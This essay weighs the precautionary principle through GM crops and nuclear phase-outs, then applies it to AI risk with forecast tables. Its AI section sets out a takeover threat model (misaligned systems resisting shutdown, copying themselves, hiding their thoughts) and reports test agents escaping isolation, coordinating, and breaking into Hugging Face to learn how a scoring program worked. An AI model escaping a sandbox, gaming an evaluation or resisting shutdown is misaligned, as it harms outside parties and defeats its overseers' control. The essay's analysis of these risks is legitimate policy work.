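The losses from Europe's restrictions on genetically modified (GM) crops are hard to measure because most of them are crops that nobody developed or planted. European shoppers hardly noticed, since conventional food was plentiful and livestock farmers went on importing GM soya as feed. Companies noticed more, and in 2012 the German chemical company BASF announced that it would move its plant biotechnology headquarters to the United States.

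A 2016 review by a committee of the US National Academies found no substantiated evidence that GM crops on the market were riskier to eat than conventional ones, but it did find that herbicide-resistant weeds had become a major agricultural problem. The health fears look largely mistaken, while some of the environmental ones had a basis. A temporary pause in 1998, with a research programme to test the fears, would have been easy to defend under the Commission's guidelines. The bans that followed are much harder to defend as precaution, because favourable evidence did little to change them. A country may still decide democratically to reject such crops, but that is a different justification from precaution.

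### Civil nuclear power

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. By May 2012 every Japanese reactor was offline, and none returned to lasting service until 2015. Power companies burned imported fossil fuels instead, which raised electricity prices.

In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi examined whether Japan's higher electricity prices caused deaths. Prices rose by as much as 38% in some regions and much less in others, because the regions had relied on nuclear power to different degrees. The economists used these differences to estimate how much people cut their electricity use and how many more died in very cold weather, when heating protects health. They estimated about 1,280 additional deaths between 2011 and 2014 in the 21 largest cities, which have 28% of Japan's population.

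Neidell and colleagues cite 1,232 deaths from the evacuation around the plant and a projected 130 from radiation. The total, 1,362, is slightly more than their estimate of deaths from higher prices in the cities alone. If that estimate were extended to the whole country, deaths from higher prices would exceed deaths from the accident within four years.

Closing the other reactors could only prevent future accidents, so the deaths caused by closing them should be compared with the deaths those accidents would have caused, not with deaths from the accident that had already happened. Reactors on a coast prone to earthquakes may have needed new safeguards before they restarted. Still, the government would have to expect a serious accident quite soon to justify hundreds of deaths a year from cold, and that estimate leaves out deaths from dirtier air.

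Germany shut eight of its seventeen reactors within months of the Fukushima accident and closed the last three in April 2023. German reactors faced no comparable tsunami risk, so the accident revealed much less about their safety than about that of Japan's reactors. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) used hourly power plant data and a machine-learning model to estimate which plants would have run if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal and imported electricity replaced most of the lost output, at a cost to society of €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution.

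In an earlier version, a 2019 working paper, Jarvis and colleagues put the cost higher, at about $12 billion a year. They attributed over 70% of it to these deaths, of which there were about 1,100 a year, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020). These figures imply a value of at least $7.6 million for each life, and the total cost depends heavily on that choice. Even with the lower estimate in the published version, Jarvis and colleagues found that policymakers would have to significantly overestimate the risk or cost of a nuclear accident to think the exit worthwhile.

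Burning more coal also releases more carbon dioxide, so both countries reduced one danger while adding to others, including climate change. These cases show that the added danger can be large enough to change whether a precaution is justified.

Precaution doesn't explain most of the decline in American nuclear construction, although people sometimes add the United States to this list on the ground that fear after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island ended construction and left the country dependent on fossil fuels. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, report that by late 1975 American utilities had already deferred 122 of 191 planned reactors and cancelled nine. Borrowing had become expensive and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than forecast.

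### The record of false alarms

Hansen and Tickner wrote their chapter for the second volume of *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), a large study of past hazards by the European Environment Agency (EEA). The first volume, published in 2001, contained 14 case studies, including asbestos and CFCs. The EEA's *Twelve late lessons* examines when the first credible scientific warning came in each case and what regulators then did or failed to do. It found that regulators usually acted late despite early warnings.

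With one possible exception, the 14 cases in the first volume were all false negatives, meaning real dangers that regulators neglected. The editors had invited industry to suggest false positives, cases where precaution proved unnecessary, but received none they thought suitable, a gap the European Environment Agency later acknowledged. A collection of neglected dangers will always make precaution look wise. The one case that may have been a false alarm was the EU's ban on certain growth hormones in cattle, which went against the advice of its own scientific committee.

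To fill the gap, Hansen and Tickner looked for examples of needless regulation by searching the literature and interviewing experts, including people in industry and at think tanks. They collected 88. They counted a case as a false positive only if regulators had imposed a measure and scientists had later established, with at least "high confidence", that the suspected risk was absent. To judge this, they relied on reviews by international bodies where they could, then national reviews, then journal articles. Their published list breaks down as follows.

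| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence is still open | 32 | GM organisms |
| The risk was real | 28 | Ozone depletion |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk raised another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

The other three false positives were American decisions on food irradiation, a disease of maize and swine flu. The swine flu case was the most harmful. In early 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a virus resembling the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and one died. President Ford set aside $135 million to vaccinate the entire population. About 40 million people were vaccinated, some of them died or suffered side effects, and the epidemic never came. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until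 the virus spread, but the committee didn't seriously discuss his idea. Its members may have had a reason, since vaccine had arrived too late in the pandemics of 1957 and 1968.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are few and that fear of them is misplaced. They found four in a list of 88 complaints, most of which came from a few books by critics. The list does not include recombinant DNA. The figure mainly reflects how often the critics could prove their case by a strict standard. To estimate the error rate of precautionary regulation, Hansen and Tickner would have needed a representative sample of precautionary measures.

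The standard also makes false alarms hard to confirm. Proving that something is harmless can take decades, and if all 32 open cases turned out to be harmless but regulated, the count of false alarms would rise from 4 to 36. Cox (2007) objected in *Regulatory False Positives* that an earlier publication of the same study used questionable criteria to label highly uncertain risks "real". The Scientific Alliance, a British group hostile to precautionary regulation, complained in an article for Cambridge Network that the treatment of GM crops reads like activism. It also wrongly accused the chapter of leaving open whether the MMR vaccine is linked to autism, although Hansen and Tickner had reported that large studies found no link.

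A more serious limitation seems to be that the count covers only whether a hazard existed, not whether the remedy did more harm than good. Nuclear accidents are a real hazard, so Germany's exit from nuclear power could not count as a false positive under this definition, however many people died from coal smoke.

### What separated the successes from the failures

The cases differ most clearly in what replaced the restrained activity. Biologists could do most of their experiments with weakened bacteria, and manufacturers could cool refrigerators with other chemicals. Germany and Japan, however, replaced much of their nuclear power with fossil fuels, whose harm was already well known. Hansen and Tickner similarly noted that food irradiation, one of their false positives, mattered little to consumers because better hygiene could achieve much the same result.

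Reviewing the restrictions as evidence came in mattered almost as much. American regulators loosened the rules on recombinant DNA as fears about it faded, and governments tightened the Montreal Protocol as evidence confirmed the danger to the ozone layer. In both cases, they had arranged to study the risks while the restrictions were in place, and they acted on what they learned. European policy on GM crops formally included scientific review, but the results had little influence on the governments that opposed the crops.

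Restraint also has to cover enough of the dangerous activity. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and nearly every country eventually joined the Montreal Protocol. Europe limited GM crops, but farmers in North and South America could still plant them on a huge scale. If Taleb and his co-authors were right that such crops threaten the whole global environment, Europe would have borne the burden of its limits and gained very little protection.

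Whether a danger turns out to be real is a poor guide to whether the precaution against it was worthwhile. The risks of recombinant DNA that alarmed biologists in 1974 mostly didn't exist, but checking for them was only a small burden. Germany seems to have lost more than it gained by closing its nuclear reactors, even though the danger of an accident was real.

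## Whether AI development meets the conditions for precaution

Hardly anyone disputes that human extinction, or the deaths of hundreds of millions of people, would meet any damage condition. People disagree about whether AI meets the knowledge condition, because no AI system has yet caused a catastrophe. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) places extinction by AI among the risks whose existence scientists contest.

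Disagreement among scientists doesn't by itself rule out precaution. Boyer-Kassem notes that most writers reserve the principle for cases where nobody can make precise quantitative predictions, and AI is such a case. When the United States banned CFCs from most spray cans, scientists had proposed a plausible chemical mechanism for ozone loss but had not measured any. A comparable case for precaution on AI needs a believable account of how a disaster would happen and some sign that real systems behave that way.

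### How the disaster would happen

The usual account combines a failure of alignment with a failure of control. Alignment means getting a system to pursue the goals its makers intended, which is difficult because instructions are hard to write down completely. Druzin and colleagues borrow an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a system instructed to minimise human suffering calculates that the best solution is to have no people, because people will always find ways to suffer. Control could fail because a system can't reach most goals once it is switched off, so a capable one has a reason to prevent that even if nobody gave it the goal of surviving. It might copy itself onto other computers. Or people might have built it so deeply into power grids and banking that switching it off would also be a disaster.

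The catastrophe requires an AI system that is badly aligned, beyond human control, and capable enough to overpower humanity. Humanity could survive either of the first two failures alone, because people could correct a badly aligned system they still controlled, and a well-aligned system beyond their control would go on acting in their interest.

According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, thinks a superintelligent system would need only four skills to kill everyone: hacking, persuading people to act on its behalf, hiding its thoughts, and planning and coordination among many agents. Irving adds that AI companies deliberately train for skills very close to these.

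The closest thing to a shared scientific assessment is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published in February. They judged that existing systems lacked the abilities to escape human control but were improving in relevant areas, such as working on their own for long periods. They also found that models had become better at distinguishing tests from real use, which makes a reassuring test result weaker evidence of safety. Experts disagreed widely about how likely a loss of control was. The European Commission wrote its procedure for situations much like this one.

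### The attack on Hugging Face

Five months later, AI agents used some of these abilities together outside a laboratory. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills and believed it had isolated them. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not establish until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

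METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August. It found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

The early steps of the account have had a precedent since July and can no longer be dismissed as fanciful. In the incident, agents got past their isolation, coordinated in large numbers and attacked a real company. Their developer did not trace the attack to them until a week after it ended.

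The attack is much weaker evidence about the later steps. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation's scoring program worked, not to steal the answers. That doesn't show that AI agents would try to take power from people, or that they could keep it. A sceptic can add that the hacking is not very surprising, because OpenAI was testing the agents' ability to hack. However, the theory behind the control problem holds that, even without ambition, a system with a narrow aim will take whatever access helps it. Breaking into an outside company to learn about a scoring program fits that theory quite well.

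### The charge of speculation

In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have required developers to guard against catastrophic harm from their most advanced models, and the governor vetoed it. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, had complained that the bill would force developers to write "speculative fiction about imagined threats of machines run amok". The legal scholar John McGinnis makes a more careful case against such laws, arguing that AI's benefits are certain, that there is no consensus about the existential risk, and that any regulation aimed at that risk should wait until regulators know more.

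McGinnis's argument is weakest where it appeals to the lack of consensus. If the knowledge condition required consensus, it would have ruled out the early action on CFCs. McGinnis also relies on Sunstein's book *Laws of Fear* (2005), but Druzin and colleagues point out that Sunstein defends precaution there for catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign a probability.

A related but stronger objection is that if a story about disaster is enough to trigger the precautionary rule, there is no limit to the disasters that could trigger it. Druzin and colleagues invite this objection when they rest their case partly on general agreement that the risk from AI is "non-zero". Almost anything has a non-zero chance of contributing to the end of the world, presumably including a chess program.

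The reply is to require a plausible mechanism, as Steel's version does. Nobody can describe the steps by which a chess program would kill anyone, so that fear doesn't meet the condition. People can describe such steps for AI agents with internet access, and researchers have now observed several of them. The condition should apply to each scenario separately, because some AI scenarios have much better evidence than others. One common scenario is an intelligence explosion, in which a system improves itself so fast that it far surpasses people within months or even minutes. Druzin and colleagues admit that the improvement might instead slow down and stop, and the version that takes minutes still looks like conjecture. Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligence that turns everything, including people, into paper clips illustrates how a harmless goal could have lethal results, but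 it isn't evidence that this would happen.

This condition is strict, so the case for precaution is narrower than many campaigners would like. It covers loss of control over capable agents, and probably misuse of AI to make weapons or attack infrastructure, but not every published disaster scenario.

### Evidence that may come too late

McGinnis's advice to wait makes sense if the knowledge will arrive before the danger. Irving (2026) argues in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* that researchers won't settle their basic disagreements about AI until it is too late to change course, so people must act while the disagreements last. He thinks the time to pause is now. He puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%, though *Media Monitor* reports that he claims no precision for the number.

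This is plausible for at least one of the disagreements. Nobody can be sure that a method of controlling weaker systems will also control one that is more capable than its overseers, and if the method fails its first real test, there might be no chance to try another. Small island states made a similar argument in the 1991 climate negotiations, when the science was less settled than it is today. Vanuatu's ambassador, Robert van Lierop, said, "The proof, we fear, will kill us."

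Irving's argument can't replace the knowledge condition, though. It shows that waiting would be a mistake if the danger is real, but it gives no reason to think the danger is real, and it applies equally to any catastrophe that might arrive suddenly. The grounds for concern have to come from elsewhere, such as the mechanism and the events of July.

There is also some tension between his argument and his remedy. If the answers will come only when it is too late, a pause would have to last indefinitely or end without them. Asilomar worked partly because experiments could answer the biologists' questions within a few years. A defender of a pause would say that the answers need not come too late, because safety research might catch up if capabilities stood still. David Dalrymple, who runs a research programme at the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, gives this some support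 in Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’*. He says the science needed to make sure that AI systems are reliable probably won't arrive in time "given the economic pressure", which a pause might ease. Dalrymple himself recommends the more modest approach of controlling the systems and limiting the damage they can do.

### Whether international law already requires precaution

Druzin and colleagues argue that the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law, and that it obliges states to act against the threat of extinction by AI even though no treaty addresses that threat.

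Druzin and colleagues begin with international agreements, from which they infer that the precautionary principle protects people against uncertain hazards in general. Governments have put the principle into treaties on climate, the sea and biodiversity, but also into conventions on chemicals and biotechnology. World Trade Organization rules let a country adopt provisional food safety measures when the science is insufficient. The Rio Declaration places human beings, rather than nature for its own sake, at the centre of its concerns.

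Advocates of restraint then have to show that the precautionary principle creates a duty and not just a permission. One of their best authorities is a 2011 advisory opinion on deep-sea mining, in which judges of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea tied precaution to the ordinary duty of due diligence. Under that opinion, a state that sponsors a mining company must act where there are "plausible indications of potential risks", even if the scientific evidence is insufficient. The tribunal made the same connection in a 2024 opinion on climate change.

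Human rights law offers another route, and courts and committees already exist to hear complaints. The right to life binds states, not companies, but a state must also protect people against threats it didn't create, including natural disasters. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights wrote in a 2017 advisory opinion that a state can be responsible for significant harm abroad from activities on its territory. In 2019 the UN's Human Rights Committee wrote that states must respond to reasonably foreseeable threats to life, and that a state can violate the right even if nobody dies. In a case against Australia, the committee considered the danger from sea levels 10 to 15 years ahead.

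Serious legal authorities weigh against applying the precautionary principle to AI, and Druzin and colleagues report them fairly. The WTO panel that ruled against Europe's delays on GM crops observed that the principle's status was still under debate and that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as general law. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst argued in 2007 that, in general international law, the principle applies only to the environment. The Human Rights Committee endorsed precaution in a passage about environmental damage and climate change. In cases where police allegedly failed to protect someone, the European Court of Human Rights requires "a real and immediate risk" to life, a test that the risk of extinction from AI would probably fail.

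Druzin and colleagues also suggest that no AI product should reach the market until its developer fully understands its possible harms, a standard few complex products could meet. They concede that reversing the burden of proof in this way lacks sufficient international support. In 2010, the International Court of Justice declined to read such a reversal into a treaty in a dispute about pulp mills on the Uruguay River.

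So the claim that the law already requires precaution on AI is better read as a claim about how judges could develop the law. The more modest claim that the law would often let a government be cautious has better support. In a case about asbestos, the WTO's appeal judges held that a government may rely in good faith on a minority scientific opinion if it comes from qualified and respected sources. A country that restricted imports of AI products could cite that ruling. Even if a state had a firm legal duty to act, it might be able to meet that duty without restraining anything, by assessing the risk thoroughly, warning the public and cooperating with other states.

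### One release or the whole series

Even if the evidence is good enough, a government still has to decide what to apply the precautionary principle to. Thoma (2022) observes in *Time for caution* that serious risks typically build up over time. A single act seldom carries enough risk to trigger a precautionary principle, so the principle can prevent recklessness only if it constrains what people do over a whole period. Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, applies this to AI. Each decision to build or release a slightly more advanced system adds very little to the chance of human extinction, but together they may add a lot.

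To illustrate how large the gap can be, suppose a government forbids anything with more than a 1% chance of catastrophe, and each new AI model carries an independent 0.1% risk of one. The chance of n releases without a catastrophe is 0.999ⁿ.

| Number of releases | Chance of a catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | just under 1% |
| 11 | 1.1% |
| 40 | 3.9% |

A government that judges each release separately allows all 40 and accepts a combined risk almost four times the level it meant to forbid. The combined risk passes that level at the eleventh release, although the eleventh model is no more dangerous than the first.

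Greenhouse gases raise the same difficulty. The damage comes from all the emissions together, and no single flight changes the climate noticeably. A rule that forbade only flights that would cause serious damage would therefore not forbid any flights.

The precautionary principle doesn't specify which scope of choice is correct. Vredenburgh points out that the government can't choose a course that is right on both scopes, because they give opposite results. She says the principle would probably require going ahead with a single release, since the benefit is significant and the risk tiny. That seems too strong, because most versions give no instruction below their threshold, and recommending the release would take a separate rule, such as expected value. But her conclusion doesn't depend on this claim. If the principle never applies to any single release, it will never make a government cautious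 if that government considers releases one at a time. Vredenburgh expects politicians to choose the narrow scope, given how short-sighted they have been about climate change.

The 3.9% figure assumes that the risks are independent. If the safety of all 40 models depended on one unknown fact, such as whether current training methods produce obedient systems, the models might all be dangerous or all be safe, and the total could be as low as 0.1%. But later models are likely to be more capable than earlier ones, which could push the total well above 3.9%. Nobody knows the real figure, but the question of scope arises whenever the total is above the threshold and the individual risks are below it.

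### Judging policies or setting a budget

The natural answer is to judge policies instead of single acts. A legislature that writes a licensing law for AI is setting a rule for dozens of releases, so it should consider the combined risk of 3.9%. This seems right for a government, but it doesn't help a company, which controls only its own releases. If eight companies release five models each, every company runs a risk of about 0.5%, and each can truthfully say that it is below the threshold.

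A bigger problem is that the result depends on how many releases the government counts. Over 400 releases, the chance of catastrophe would be about 33%, and almost any repeated activity with some fatal risk will cross a 1% threshold if the government counts for long enough. If the government instead reviews its law every year and expects ten releases a year, the chance for each review period stays below 1%. Officials could therefore change the verdict just by changing the date of the next review.

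A government could also set a cumulative risk budget, as climate policy does with carbon. It would cap the total risk at 1% and subtract each release's risk from what remains. This is attractive because a developer that halved the risk of its models would leave room for about 20 releases instead of ten.

Thoma's work suggests that such a limit is likely to fail in practice, partly because thresholds are vague. Hardly anyone could explain why a total risk of 1% is acceptable and 1.1% isn't, so one more release never seems to matter. Stefánsson finds a related problem in rules that give avoiding catastrophe absolute priority, such as the one Bartha defends. Such a rule either lets choices go round in a circle, leads to paralysis, or gives extreme consequences to the smallest possible difference in value. With the 40 models, paralysis would mean blocking the first one because of its 0.1% risk.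 An extreme consequence would be treating the tenth model as harmless and the eleventh as intolerable.

Thoma's other reason is that people tend to ignore risks that have already passed. After ten releases without a catastrophe, banning the eleventh because of dangers that never materialised seems hard to justify. Ordinary decision theory also leaves out past risks, since it compares only future consequences. But a regulator who always considers only the next ten releases will find a risk of just under 1% every time, and will end up allowing all 40.

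Carbon budgets mostly avoid this problem because carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere, so past emissions are still doing harm. Some risks from AI also persist. Once a company has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), it can't recall them, so any danger they pose continues. A sensible budget would therefore count published weights, but it could probably disregard an internal experiment that ended harmlessly, since that may leave no danger behind.

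Measurement is a bigger obstacle. Engineers can estimate a power station's emissions in tonnes, but nobody knows how to show that a model carries a risk of 0.1% rather than 1%. Osborne and Barez (2026), in *Expert Comment*, describe an urgent need for better tools to measure the safety of advanced AI. Until those tools exist, a risk budget in percentages would mainly reflect the opinions of the people who drew it up.

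The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne think an accident is a more promising route to a ban on dangerous AI than careful reflection on risk. Vredenburgh agrees that it is more likely to work, but she doubts that anyone could pursue it ethically. A regulator who kept safety rules loose in the hope of a useful disaster would be using the victims as a mere means to protect others. The accident would also have to be severe enough to change politics, but not so severe that it ended political life.

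### Decisive and accumulative risk

Hoping for a warning accident assumes that there will be one, but Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes a way in which there might not be. Decisive risk, in her terms, is the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Accumulative risk comes from many smaller disruptions that AI causes over a long time. They weaken society's ability to recover, until some shock sets off an irreversible collapse.

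Kasirzadeh's illustration is set in 2035. Forged videos and personalised propaganda have made people distrust the news, criminals have broken into the networked devices in millions of homes, and governments use AI to watch their citizens. Trading programs have made markets unstable. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets collapse, governments can't coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars, though a world without the earlier damage might have restored power and order. She compares the process to the build-up of greenhouse gases and nuclear arsenals, where each emission or warhead seems minor.

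One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing COVID-19, which disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere within months. But the world economy recovered, which supports her critics. Another objection is that such a process is too complex to predict. She answers that the complexity is realistic and that researchers should build simulations of it. That is a reasonable research plan, but the knowledge condition is still only partly met. The elements of her scenario are well documented, but there is very little evidence that they would lead to an irreversible collapse.

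Accumulation also makes the scope problem worse. In the example of the 40 releases, only the probabilities add up, and each model could in principle cause the whole catastrophe. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, the severity adds up as well. A stolen identity or a forged video isn't a catastrophe even if certain to happen, so it would never meet the damage condition. Only the combined effect on society could meet it, and no single company or regulator is responsible for that effect.

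Officials worried about accumulative risk would therefore need to watch different things. Vredenburgh's example is banking. Over decades of deregulation, banks kept less and less cash in reserve, but the system still looked sturdy because a bank that ran short could borrow from another. Small failures gave no warning and did not lead to stricter rules. After the financial crisis, central banks turned to stress tests, which estimate how banks would cope with a sudden shock. A similar test for AI might check whether a hospital network or an electricity grid could keep working if the AI system it relied on failed or came under an attacker's control.

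Kasirzadeh wants different institutions for the two kinds of risk. For decisive risk she favours strict central control, perhaps under a treaty like the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. For accumulative risk she proposes a network of local and regional bodies, similar to environmental protection agencies. She would also avoid making all critical infrastructure depend on the same very powerful AI, so that one failure could not spread everywhere.

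Restraint, in the sense of limits on developing more capable AI, addresses the decisive risk much better than the accumulative risk. If every laboratory stopped training larger models, a takeover by a future superintelligence would become less likely, but businesses and governments would keep installing existing models, which are good enough for propaganda and surveillance. Slowing the next generation would help by giving institutions more time to adapt, but limits on use and regular stress tests would do more to reduce the accumulative risk.

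## AI compared with nuclear weapons and climate change

The 2023 statement that placed AI beside nuclear war gave no estimate of either risk. The best-known comparison of AI, nuclear weapons and climate change comes from the philosopher Toby Ord, who published his own odds of an existential catastrophe within a hundred years in *The Precipice* (2020). In his February 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord did not revise the numbers, but he judged that the risk from climate change had fallen, the risk from nuclear war had risen, and the changes in AI pointed in no clear direction. He had warned readers not to treat the odds as objective or precise. They were meant to show "the right order of magnitude", as quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*.

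In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October, 169 people made forecasts about global disasters, tried to persuade one another, and then gave final forecasts. About half were superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-term predictions, mostly about politics and economics. The rest were experts. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, compares them with the nuclear results.

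Most later surveys cover a single danger. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace* asked nuclear experts and superforecasters about the period up to 2045. The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in December 2024, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the results, which came out only in September 2026. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) consulted 272 AI experts in three rounds in late 2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a standing panel's answers from May and June. An updated version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds the average forecast on Metaculus, a website where anyone can make predictions.

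### The estimates

| Source and date | Respondents | Outcome | AI | Nuclear | Climate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Ord himself | Existential catastrophe within 100 years | 10% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Hadshar, Forecasting Research Institute, 2022 | Experts (30 on AI, 13 on nuclear) | Over 10% of people die within five years, by 2100 | 12% | 8% | – |
| Same tournament | 88 superforecasters | Same | 2.13% | 4% | – |
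| Same tournament | Experts (29 on AI, 13 on nuclear) | Fewer than 5,000 people left, by 2100 | 3% | 0.55% | – |
| Same tournament | 88 superforecasters | Same | 0.38% | 0.074% | – |
| *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace*, 2024 | 110 nuclear experts | Nuclear weapons kill at least 10 million people, by 2045 | – | 5% | – |
| Same survey | 41 superforecasters | Same | – | 1% | – |
| Portfolio, December 2024 | AI researchers | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe loss of human power; no end date | 10% | – | – |
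| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, late 2025 | 272 AI experts | For example, over 1 million deaths or $100 billion lost, by 2030 | Over 10% for each of 18 risks | – | – |
| *The Economics of p(doom)*, March 2026 | Metaculus users | Extinction or near-extinction, by 2100 | About 3% | – | – |
| Forecasting Research Institute, May–June 2026 | AI experts | Over 10% of people die within five years, by 2100 | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid | – | – |

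The figures from the tournament, the nuclear survey, the AI Impacts survey and the 2026 panel are medians.

Only Ord's row includes climate change. *Probability of extinction for various types of catastrophes* (Grilo, 2022) combines Metaculus forecasts with personal guesses, and gives climate change and geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate) about a third of the relative weight that Ord did. So the claim that climate change is a small existential risk is based on very few estimates, although none of them puts the risk near that from AI.

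Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but they thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. Dividing their extinction estimates by their catastrophe estimates gives about an 18% chance that an AI catastrophe would cause extinction, compared with 2% for a nuclear catastrophe. For experts, the figures are 25% and 7%. These percentages are rough because medians don't divide exactly, but both groups clearly thought an AI catastrophe would be much more likely than a nuclear one to kill everyone.

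Forecasters in the tournament noted that a nuclear war would probably hit the Northern Hemisphere hardest and leave people alive in places like isolated Pacific islands. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) points out that AI faces a similar obstacle, because a process that wrecked the world's institutions would still need another way to kill the survivors. Unlike fallout, an AI that could plan might go after them. Sceptics in the tournament replied that it would have little reason to devote resources to killing millions of people in remote places.

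Some of the larger percentages are for much smaller disasters. The median expert on the institute's 2026 panel also gave a 62% probability to an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050. In the survey of 272 experts, a $100 billion loss is also enough to count as a catastrophe, and Hurricane Katrina did more damage than that in 2005. The AI Impacts question also covers a permanent loss of human power, an outcome the nuclear surveys don't include.

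The estimates depend at least as much on who is asked. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a later project in which 22 people who disagreed about AI worked together on the question. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, more than 160 times the sceptical group's 0.12%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people attending an event at Harvard were asked a version of the AI Impacts question beforehand and gave a median answer of between 40% and 60%. AI researchers had given a median of 5% in 2023.

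By December 2024 the researchers' median had doubled to 10%, and about a quarter of them gave 25% or more. Only a tenth of those invited replied, and Portfolio reports that the survey probably underrepresents people at the leading companies. The wording of questions also changed the answers a great deal. In the same survey, researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but that every occupation would be automated only by 2098, and nobody knows why the gap is so large.

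The tournament's AI forecasts are also old, because forecasters stopped updating them on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. Hadshar reports that in a follow-up survey, superforecasters raised their estimate of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1% on the assumption that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would arrive by 2070. Much of their optimism therefore came from doubt that such AI would arrive soon.

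These disagreements are too large for a rule with a numerical threshold. A rule against any activity with more than a 1% chance of existential catastrophe would allow AI development under the sceptics' estimate and forbid it under the concerned group's. Gardiner's version of the principle handles this better because it applies when estimates are very insecure. Its other conditions must still hold, including that decision-makers care little about the gains.

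### What the numbers rest on

Ord breaks the danger from climate change into how much carbon people emit, how much warming that carbon causes and how much damage the warming does. Physics constrains the warming. If nothing else changed, doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by about 1.2°C, but water vapour and clouds amplify this by an amount that is hard to calculate. For about forty years, scientists put the likely warming from a doubling between 1.5°C and 4.5°C. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, a UN scientific body, has since narrowed the range to 2.5°C to 4°C and considers it 95% likely that the warming would be below 5°C.

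Most of the existential risk came from the possibility of extreme warming, so the narrower range reduced it. Emissions are also now well below the worst path that scientists had modelled, which reduced the risk further. But no climate model calculates whether a civilisation at 5°C of warming would recover from famine and war, and Ord's estimate of one in a thousand includes his own judgement about that.

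Nuclear forecasters have a historical record instead, but it is a poor guide to such a rare event. Some used the rule of three: if an event hasn't occurred in *n* trials, its chance per trial is probably below 3/*n*. No nuclear catastrophe on the tournament's scale occurred in the 77 years from 1945 to 2022, so the yearly risk is probably below 3/77, or about 3.9%. But a yearly risk of 3.9% would mean about a 95% chance of such a catastrophe over the 78 years to 2100, so the record is compatible with almost any estimate of the risk this century.

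Near misses give some evidence about how likely nuclear war is. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, received a satellite warning of incoming American missiles and correctly judged that it was false. Some forecasters tried to count such incidents and estimate the chance that each would have led to war. If there were ten incidents, a 1% chance for each would make the chance of war over the whole period about 10%, while a 10% chance for each would make it about 65%. Historians can document the incidents, but the Forecasting Research Institute reports that forecasters found adjusting their estimates for near misses very subjective, and some near misses may still be secret.

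Forecasters also disagreed sharply about nuclear winter, the theory that soot from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests. Some thought that even a war between India and Pakistan could cause one, while others doubted that a global war would. The models have not been tested against a real nuclear war. Ord had kept his nuclear estimate low partly because he knew of no scientific account of how a war with today's arsenals would cause extinction.

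Forecasters have neither a physical model of an AI catastrophe nor a long record to draw on, so they rely on chains of argument. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith assigned probabilities to four steps by 2070: that people can build powerful planning systems (65%), that they have strong incentives to do so (80%), that systems which don't seek power are much harder to build than ones that do but are still attractive to use (40%), and that some systems then seek power in very damaging ways (65%). Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps. Multiplied together, they give about 14%, and his later steps bring the chance of an existential catastrophe down to 5%.

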